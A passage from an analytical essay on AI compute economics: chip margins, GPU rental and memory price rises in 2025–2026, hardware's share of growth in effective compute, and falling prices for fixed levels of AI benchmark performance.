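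A high margin also leaves room for a one-off price cut. If competition pushed Nvidia's margin from 75 to 50 per cent, its prices would halve, equivalent to 1.7 years of progress at 49 per cent a year. The proportional saving is smaller for a whole data centre because the chip is only part of the cost. Selling the $26,000 H100 at a production cost of $6,500 would cut the assumed $50,000 outlay to $30,500 and bring a forecast date forward by about 1.2 years.

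Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at procurement cost, which includes no profit for the designer. Nvidia's prices do include its profit, so comparisons between them are misleading. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 on Epoch's scale of performance per dollar and Nvidia's GB300 scored 2.33. If Google sold the TPU at a 60 per cent margin, the two would score about the same. If Nvidia sold the GB300 at production cost, it would score about 9.3, well above the TPU, assuming Nvidia's margin is 75 per cent.

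The procurement price leaves out Google's design costs, but it is still the right one for forecasting what Google can afford. It doesn't apply to a start-up that has to buy chips on the market. Google began selling TPUs to outside customers in 2026, and Epoch AI plans to switch to the average price that all TPU customers pay. That switch could lower the TPU's measured value for money even if the chip stays the same.

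Mixing price types has distorted Epoch's sales-weighted trend much less. When the average includes only the A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300, it rises from 0.75 in early 2023 to 2.13 in late 2025, or 46 per cent a year, compared with 40 per cent for all chips. Cheap in-house chips therefore did not cause the improvement in the average.

### Rents rose, and memory prices rose faster

Most GPU rentals take place under private contracts, so advertised prices are a poor guide to the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers seldom change their on-demand rates. When demand rises, their spare capacity runs out first, and the posted price jumps later. AI laboratories reserve large clusters for four or five years at a time. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive sign of a shortage, and surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about them each month.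 It also arranges some rentals, so it isn't neutral.

For later in 2026, 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports rates from the computing exchange Ornn.

| Date | Measure of H100 rent | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | 2.35 |
| Early August 2026 | Ornn | 2.69 |
| Early September 2026 | Ornn | 3.28 |
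| Mid-October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised rates, median | 3.53 |

The rows come from different indices, which accounts for the apparent drop between September and October, but the completed-rental index rose 4.6 per cent in the 30 days to mid-October. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an attempt to combine short-term and contract prices while limiting jumps caused by changes in the available offers.

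The one-year contracts give the clearest comparison. New chips improve by 49 per cent a year. If rents on old chips had fallen to match, the October rate of $1.70 would have dropped to $1.44 by March. The actual March rate was 63 per cent higher than that. Before late 2025, most people in the market expected Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down considerably.

Scarcity also narrows the gap in arithmetic per dollar between chip generations. In September, Ornn's rental rate for a B200 was $6.75, about twice the H100's. If a B200 is as fast as the GB200, it does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so a renter who switched got only about a fifth more arithmetic per dollar. At Epoch's purchase prices, the GB200 does about three-quarters more arithmetic per dollar than the H100.

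Posted prices for groups of chips are harder to interpret. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median rate for GPUs released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The first figure must come largely from AMD's MI300X, because the group's Nvidia chips were barely on sale. The median for GPUs from 2020–2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older ones fell from $1.77 to $1.06, so the shortage didn't raise the price of every old chip.

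Memory prices rose much more sharply. By early 2026, SemiAnalysis' model put contract prices for two standard kinds of working memory at about four and five times their level a year earlier. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the security-policy think tank CNAS, reports that some working-memory prices rose more than 600 per cent during 2025, and flash storage prices more than 300 per cent. One cause is that the high-bandwidth memory used for AI takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each factory line that switches to it leaves much less memory for phones and laptops.

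These increases are for ordinary memory, and prices for high-bandwidth memory may have moved differently. If the B200's memory doubled in price, each chip would cost $2,900 more to make. Nvidia could raise the price of a $35,000 chip by that amount (8 per cent), or by $14,500 (41 per cent) to keep an 80 per cent margin on the extra cost. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices by much more than their component costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which tightened the rental market further.

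The change appeared late in official statistics. FRED Blog's *AI investment and semiconductor prices* shows the US producer price index for semiconductors and other electronic components rising about 19 per cent between January and May 2026. The index had hardly moved during earlier shortages. It covers only US producers, so it reflects Taiwanese chips and Korean memory indirectly at best. US consumer prices for computers were also rising year on year, for only the second time in 15 years, according to Counterpoint Research, which blames the memory shortage.

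### Can better AI make computing dearer?

If AI itself causes shortages, the price of computing could mislead forecasters most when transformative AI is close. The argument has four premises:

1. As AI becomes more useful, customers want more computing at any given price.
2. Chipmakers can't expand production as fast as that demand grows.
3. Sellers respond by raising prices.
4. The AI creating the demand is a step towards transformative AI.

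If all four hold, hardware gets more expensive as transformative AI approaches. Someone who extrapolated from the H100's recent rental prices would conclude that the required computing will never become affordable.

There is good evidence that demand has grown with usefulness. CNAS reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI compared demand with what the world's Blackwell chips could supply if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input. Epoch estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, partly by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The chips could therefore meet this demand if requests were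 short, but perhaps not if they were long.

Epoch's rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for capacity. At those rates, demand catches up with a fivefold surplus of capacity in about a year and a half. After that, the price of running a fixed model grows at a continuous rate of

(ln 10 − ln 3.4) / ε,

where ε is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises 1 per cent. If ε is 2, the price rises about 72 per cent a year, and if it is 4, about 31 per cent. SemiAnalysis thinks customers are insensitive to price for now, because AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost. But the tenfold figure comes from token counts that mix large and small models, over a period when many prices changed, so it may be well off for any fixed model.

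Supply is slow to respond because chip factories take two to four years to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. According to CNAS, the companies held back because customers' duplicate orders during the pandemic had left them with excess capacity. Repeated slumps have also reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones.

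Prices have only partly reflected the shortage. Rental and memory prices rose, but chips bought in 2025 still gave 91 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Epoch's purchase data stop at the end of 2025, before the worst of the shortage. Chipmakers also ration supply instead of raising prices enough to clear the market. TSMC reserves capacity for dependable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, and much production is committed under long-term contracts. Purchase prices can therefore look normal even when buyers can't get chips.

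The link to transformative AI is the weakest part of the argument. Chip prices can rise for unrelated reasons, such as cryptocurrency mining or stockpiling. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which cloud companies order hardware ahead of expected price rises, and those orders raise prices. A shortage shows that people expect to profit from computing, but they may be wrong.

Higher prices also don't necessarily delay the crossing date. In the formula, doubling the price halves the computing a dollar buys, but doubling the budget cancels this out. If companies pay more because AI earns them more, their date doesn't change. University researchers with fixed grants do face a delay, and CNAS proposes larger public subsidies for them.

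The usual reply is that supply growth and competition restore the long-run decline in prices. Packaging capacity limited AI chip production in 2023, but manufacturers expanded it, and by 2026 SemiAnalysis called it "tight but easing". AI companies can also outbid other industries for some inputs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four designers of AI chips took more than 90 per cent of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production, which left logic capacity that they could bid for. However, CNAS reports that this capacity is running out for the newest manufacturing processes.

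Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Users can switch to smaller models that match last year's best ones, so the price of a given capability can fall while hardware prices rise. Memory makers have often built too much capacity in response to booms, which later lowered prices.

The reply is convincing for a forecast that reaches into the 2040s. Even if scarcity doubled prices permanently, it would delay the forecast date by only 1.7 years at 49 per cent growth a year. A lasting rise in prices would require demand to outgrow supply year after year. The reply is much less reassuring for a forecast of the next few years, because factories started today may open too late. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to meet demand in 2027, while SK Hynix's chief executive said the memory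 shortage could last until 2030.

### Tracking silicon instead of dollars

One proposal is to separate what engineers control from what the market does to prices:

FLOP/s per dollar = (FLOP/s per mm² of silicon) × (mm² of silicon per dollar).

Applied to two Nvidia chips, with speeds adjusted for number length and prices inferred from Epoch's data, the split gives:

| | H100 | GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
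| Speed, trillion bit-operations per second | 15,840 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| Area of logic silicon, mm² | about 800 | about 1,600 | 2.0 |
| Price | $26,000 | about $37,300 | 1.4 |
| Speed per mm² | 19.8 | 25.0 | 1.26 |
| Silicon per $1,000, mm² | 30.8 | 42.9 | 1.39 |

The GB200 offers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar, but more than half of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from getting more silicon per dollar. This gives forecasters less reason to expect the next generation to repeat the whole improvement.

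Silicon per dollar is still a mixture of production costs and profit, however. Splitting it again helps:

mm² per dollar = (mm² per dollar of production cost) × (1 − m).

A B200 has about 0.25 mm² of logic silicon per dollar of production cost, but only 0.046 mm² per dollar of a $35,000 purchase price. The margin can't stay below zero for long, so shrinking it can produce one large gain in performance per dollar but not a permanent trend. In one set of guesses for the twenty years to 2045, speed per area grows 25 per cent a year, cheaper manufacturing adds 5 per cent a year, and a shrinking margin cuts prices fourfold in total. Together, these raise performance per dollar by about 41 per cent a year. Once the margin stops shrinking, growth drops to 31 per cent.

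This approach's main weakness is that it ignores memory, which Epoch AI estimates costs far more than logic dies. If the price of the B200's memory doubled, silicon per dollar of production cost would fall from 0.25 to 0.17 mm², even though the price of silicon hadn't changed. The factors also depend on one another, because chip sales fund the research that makes transistors smaller. Past progress came partly from one-off gains, so a forecaster who removes the known ones without allowing for new ones will probably underestimate future progress.

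In a severe shortage, a forecaster can leave dollars out of the calculation and multiply speed per unit of chip area by the area of AI chips the world produces and by the share one company obtains. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, similarly separated world supply from one company's share. It projected that the leading AI company's computing power would grow fortyfold by December 2027, with about tenfold coming from growth in the world's stock and most of the rest from the company's larger share of it. This method suits forecasts a few years ahead, when existing factories limit production. Over decades, companies can build new factories, and how many they build depends on price.

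## How much of AI progress comes from cheaper hardware?

Cheaper hardware accounts for about a quarter of the recent growth in the computing used to train leading AI models. It accounts for only about an eighth of the growth in effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. The rest of that growth comes from companies spending more and researchers improving algorithms.

### Splitting the growth

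Effective compute is the product of three factors, the first two of which make up physical computing:

effective compute = spending × computing per dollar × algorithmic gain.

When factors multiply, the logarithms of their yearly growth add up, so each factor's share of the growth can be measured as its share of the total logarithm. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and computing per dollar grows 1.49-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms improve sixfold a year, so that each year developers need a sixth as much computing to reach the same capability.

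| Source of growth | Growth a year | Natural logarithm | Share of physical growth | Share of effective growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.49-fold | 0.40 | 24% | 12% |
| More spending | 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 76% | 36% |
| Better algorithms | 6-fold | 1.79 | – | 52% |
| All three | 31-fold | 3.44 | – | 100% |

Hardware and spending together imply 5.2-fold growth in physical computing, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of fivefold.

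If computing per dollar had improved by 22 per cent a year instead of 49 (half as fast on a logarithmic scale) and nothing else had changed, effective compute would have grown 26-fold a year instead of 31-fold. At that rate, ten years' worth of growth would have taken about seven months longer.

Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth in training compute covers the period since 2020, but its price series starts in 2023. Hardware's share of physical growth drops to 19 per cent if computing per dollar grew by 33 per cent a year, as in Epoch's older sample of graphics chips. The share rises to 31 per cent if training costs grew only 2.4-fold a year, the rate that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates for the period since 2016.

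The rate of algorithmic progress is more uncertain, but hardware's share of effective growth stays low across a wide range of rates. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Alexander used in his retrospective on Cotra's model, the share is just under 15 per cent. At tenfold a year it is 10 per cent. Even at Cotra's original assumption of about 30 per cent a year, it is only 21 per cent, because spending has grown much faster than chips have improved.

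### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic progress is inferred rather than observed directly. The method behind the sixfold estimate first places AI models on a common capability scale, based on their scores on many benchmarks. As Epoch AI explains, a statistical analysis of leading models then estimates how much of the improvement came from more training compute and how much from better software. The software share can therefore also include the effects of better training data, practice on benchmark questions, and errors in the estimates of training compute.

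Those mistakes may be large, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic released some of its figures in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, but still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

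Anthropic's disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so its largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, as the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), so its experience may not apply to them.

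Correcting such overestimates would barely change hardware's share of effective growth. Suppose outsiders estimated training computing correctly in 2020 but put it three times too high by 2026. Physical computing would then have grown about 4.3-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold. Outsiders often infer a run's cost from its computing, so estimated growth in spending would also fall, to about 2.9-fold a year. The correction doesn't change how capable the models are, so algorithms must have improved about 7.2-fold a year instead of sixfold. Hardware's share would stay at 12 per cent because its contribution is calculated from chip prices, not from estimates of training runs.

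Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from computing that estimates of training compute leave out. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan uses these results to show how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which it practises tasks and learns from the results. But reinforcement learning also takes computing, and models trained to reason at length use more computing on every answer.

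Open-weight models show a similar pattern. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared reasoning models whose underlying text prediction was equally good. Their capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. So roughly half of the progress came from something other than better text prediction, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of extra computing.

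Some algorithms also help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was equivalent to having six times as much computing in training runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as much at 10¹⁷. The researchers extrapolated this to 91 times at the scale of training runs in 2017, when the Transformer appeared. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also singles out a 2022 correction to the rule for how large a model to train with a given amount of computing.

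When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, part of the gain should be credited to whatever made the larger scale possible, including cheaper hardware. Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, each tenfold increase in computing multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about 2.2. If all algorithmic progress behaved this way, hardware's share of effective growth would rise from 12 to about 15 per cent.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the size of this effect depends on how one measures progress. He thinks AI companies probably compare their methods every few months, when the scale has changed little, so the effect should be smaller in their own estimates. It will be much larger in a comparison across a decade, and a forecaster who uses such a comparison to predict progress at constant scale will overestimate that progress.

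### Does hardware also matter indirectly?

Researchers need computing to test new algorithms, so cheaper hardware can speed up algorithmic progress too. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that AI tools make engineers at a leading laboratory 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. One reason is that research depends on computing for experiments as well as on engineers' work.

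Spending figures suggest that final training runs use a small part of a laboratory's computing. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million on H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, at the $2.74 an hour that neoclouds charged for each H100 in October 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even several such runs a quarter would leave most of that money for experiments, serving customers and other uses. The share that goes to experiments matters a great deal to the question of how much progress comes from cheaper hardware, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing as one of three measures the public should be able to track.

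Spending has driven most of the growth in computing for both experiments and final training runs. If cheaper chips provide 24 per cent of the growth in experimental computing, they account for at most 24 per cent of the resulting algorithmic progress. As long as spending keeps growing at its current pace, this limits how much the indirect effect of cheaper chips on algorithms can raise hardware's share of AI progress.

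That pace can't last. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and now runs at close to $40 billion annually. At that growth rate, it would reach $30 trillion, about the size of the whole US economy, in under five years. Laboratories can also increase their computing by taking a larger share of the world's supply, but not for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. They could perhaps double or triple their computing by taking over the rest.

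The next table shows hardware's share of effective growth if spending grows at today's rate and if it grows by 3 per cent a year, roughly in line with the economy. Both cases start from sixfold algorithmic progress. The rows differ in how much of that progress depends on growth in the computing used for experiments.

| Algorithmic progress that depends on growth in computing | Spending grows 3.5-fold a year | Spending grows 3% a year |
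|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 18% |
| Half | 18% | 40% |
| All | 24% | 93% |

In the middle row, effective compute grows 31-fold a year while spending is growing rapidly but only 4.7-fold afterwards. Algorithmic progress slows because computing for experiments grows more slowly, and cheaper hardware provides nearly all the remaining growth in computing. The calculation is crude because it ignores factors such as growth in the number of researchers. AI systems that do research could also keep algorithms improving without more chips. McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, expects AI's growing share of algorithmic research to speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much. If he is right, the top row is closer to the truth and hardware stays a minor factor even after spending levels off.

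Cheaper hardware may also lead people to spend more on computing. If a 1 per cent fall in price makes customers use 2 per cent more computing, falling prices account for about half of the growth in physical computing instead of a quarter. If customers use exactly 1 per cent more, their spending doesn't change and the share stays at a quarter. SemiAnalysis thinks customers currently care little about price, which suggests a response below 1 per cent and would make even a quarter too high. Customers may respond more strongly to price once AI has to compete for less valuable work.

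### Pricing performance instead of hardware

A forecaster can track the price of getting a given level of performance from an AI system. This price reflects hardware, algorithms and sellers' profits together, so the forecaster doesn't have to separate them.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running three benchmarks on many models between April 2024 and November 2025. GPQA-Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, AIME contest mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified programming tasks. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. Counting tokens matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but use a great many. They then fitted

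ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · ln( score / (1 − score) ) + β₂ · (time in years).

β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score, just as a hedonic index of chips gives the change in cost at constant quality. The main sample excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold a year, but it comes from 13 data points and its 90 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen.

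Gundlach and colleagues divided each rate by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which gave 3.7-fold for GPQA-Diamond, 8.2-fold for AIME and 3.3-fold for SWE-bench Verified. They treated Rahman's 30 per cent as a yearly fall in cost, but it is growth in performance per dollar, so the divisor should be 1.30. This correction raises the GPQA-Diamond rate to 4.1-fold and the AIME rate to 9.0-fold.

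Competition between sellers can also lower prices without technical progress. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can run it, and its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware that runs it. Prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. After adjusting for hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attributed the remaining threefold fall to algorithms.

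That result depends on following only the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the cost of achieving a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the gain from hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers optimise many models for other goals, such as speed or abilities the benchmark doesn't test. The threefold rate doesn't contradict the sixfold rate of Ho and colleagues, because the first is for running models and the second is for training them.

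Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The study looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Hardware that improves by 49 per cent a year would account for only a 1.8-fold fall over 18 months.

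The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. At first it drops by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later it drops by 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that this may be because companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

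Zhu's price index for AI services falls much more slowly. In its November 2026 version, the price of a token at constant quality fell by about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. The table divides each rate by 1.49, Epoch AI's figure for hardware.

| Series | Fall in price a year | Fall after removing hardware | Hardware's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached performance | 75-fold | 50-fold | 9% |
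| Roodman, average | 13-fold | 8.7-fold | 16% |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 26% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | 11.7-fold | 7.8-fold | 16% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 24% |
| Zhu, constant quality | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold | 78% |

The estimate of hardware's share depends more on the choice of price series than on what is known about hardware. Roodman and Gundlach's group followed the cheapest models at each level of performance, while Zhu's index covers all models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. The cheapest suitable model is the relevant one for judging when AI becomes cheap enough for a particular job. Zhu's index is better for measuring price changes across the market, and it didn't fall between January and July 2026.

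All these series use list prices, which sellers can also cut at their own expense. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how the curve would look if it included AI companies' losses. If investors have been covering part of the cost of each answer, some of the price drop could reverse without any change in technology. The open-weight results should be less affected, since a company that rents out somebody else's model has less reason to subsidise it for long.

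### What the price of performance leaves out

A level of AI performance has a market price only once some system can reach it. The o3 example begins in January 2025. Ten years earlier, no computer could perform at that level, so it had no market price. Transformative AI has no price yet either, but we can at least use a hardware forecast to predict a date for it if we have an estimate of the hardware it requires.

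Trends in the price of performance can help estimate how long a new AI ability takes to become cheaper than human labour. Suppose a new system costs a hundred times as much as a person who does the same work. If its price follows Roodman and Bye's pattern, with the quarterly fall slowing steadily from 66 to 32 per cent over two years, the system matches the person's cost after about 17 months. With cheaper hardware alone, and performance per dollar rising 49 per cent a year, this would take eleven and a half years. On those figures, an AI system could become cheaper than human labour soon after it first works, and most of the uncertainty about when that happens lies in when the system first works.

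But benchmarks are a poor proxy for human work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye, writing as Mira, argued that finished work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, so the price of finished work should fall more slowly. Zhu tried to estimate prices per completed task and couldn't establish any decline. This supports Mira's view only weakly, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 best-value models in Epoch AI's data.

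Benchmarks also become less reliable with age, as their questions leak into training data and developers learn what is on them. A cheap new model may then match an expensive old one on the benchmark but not on unfamiliar problems, which makes the price of a fixed ability seem to fall faster than it does. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine older benchmarks to which one of the tests could be applied. Replacing old benchmarks with new ones avoids the leaks but interrupts the series, much as a change of number format interrupts a series of chip prices.

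The best available performance has been getting more expensive, even as prices for older abilities fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can occur together. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computing, the best answer becomes ten times as expensive. The FAR.AI talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* traces the pattern to reasoning models, which become more accurate on many tasks the longer they work. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on one set of puzzles.

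Some of the progress on benchmarks reflects higher spending per answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, the best-value models improved on GPQA-Diamond only about half as fast as they did without that adjustment. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and programming. On GPQA-Diamond, the difference disappeared when they looked only at the seven record-setting models, but seven is too few for a firm conclusion.

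The first transformative system will probably be among the more expensive ones, since developers tend to reach new abilities by using more computing than anyone has before. There will be no past prices for it to extrapolate from. How many copies its owner can afford to run in the first months will depend largely on the chips available and what they cost.
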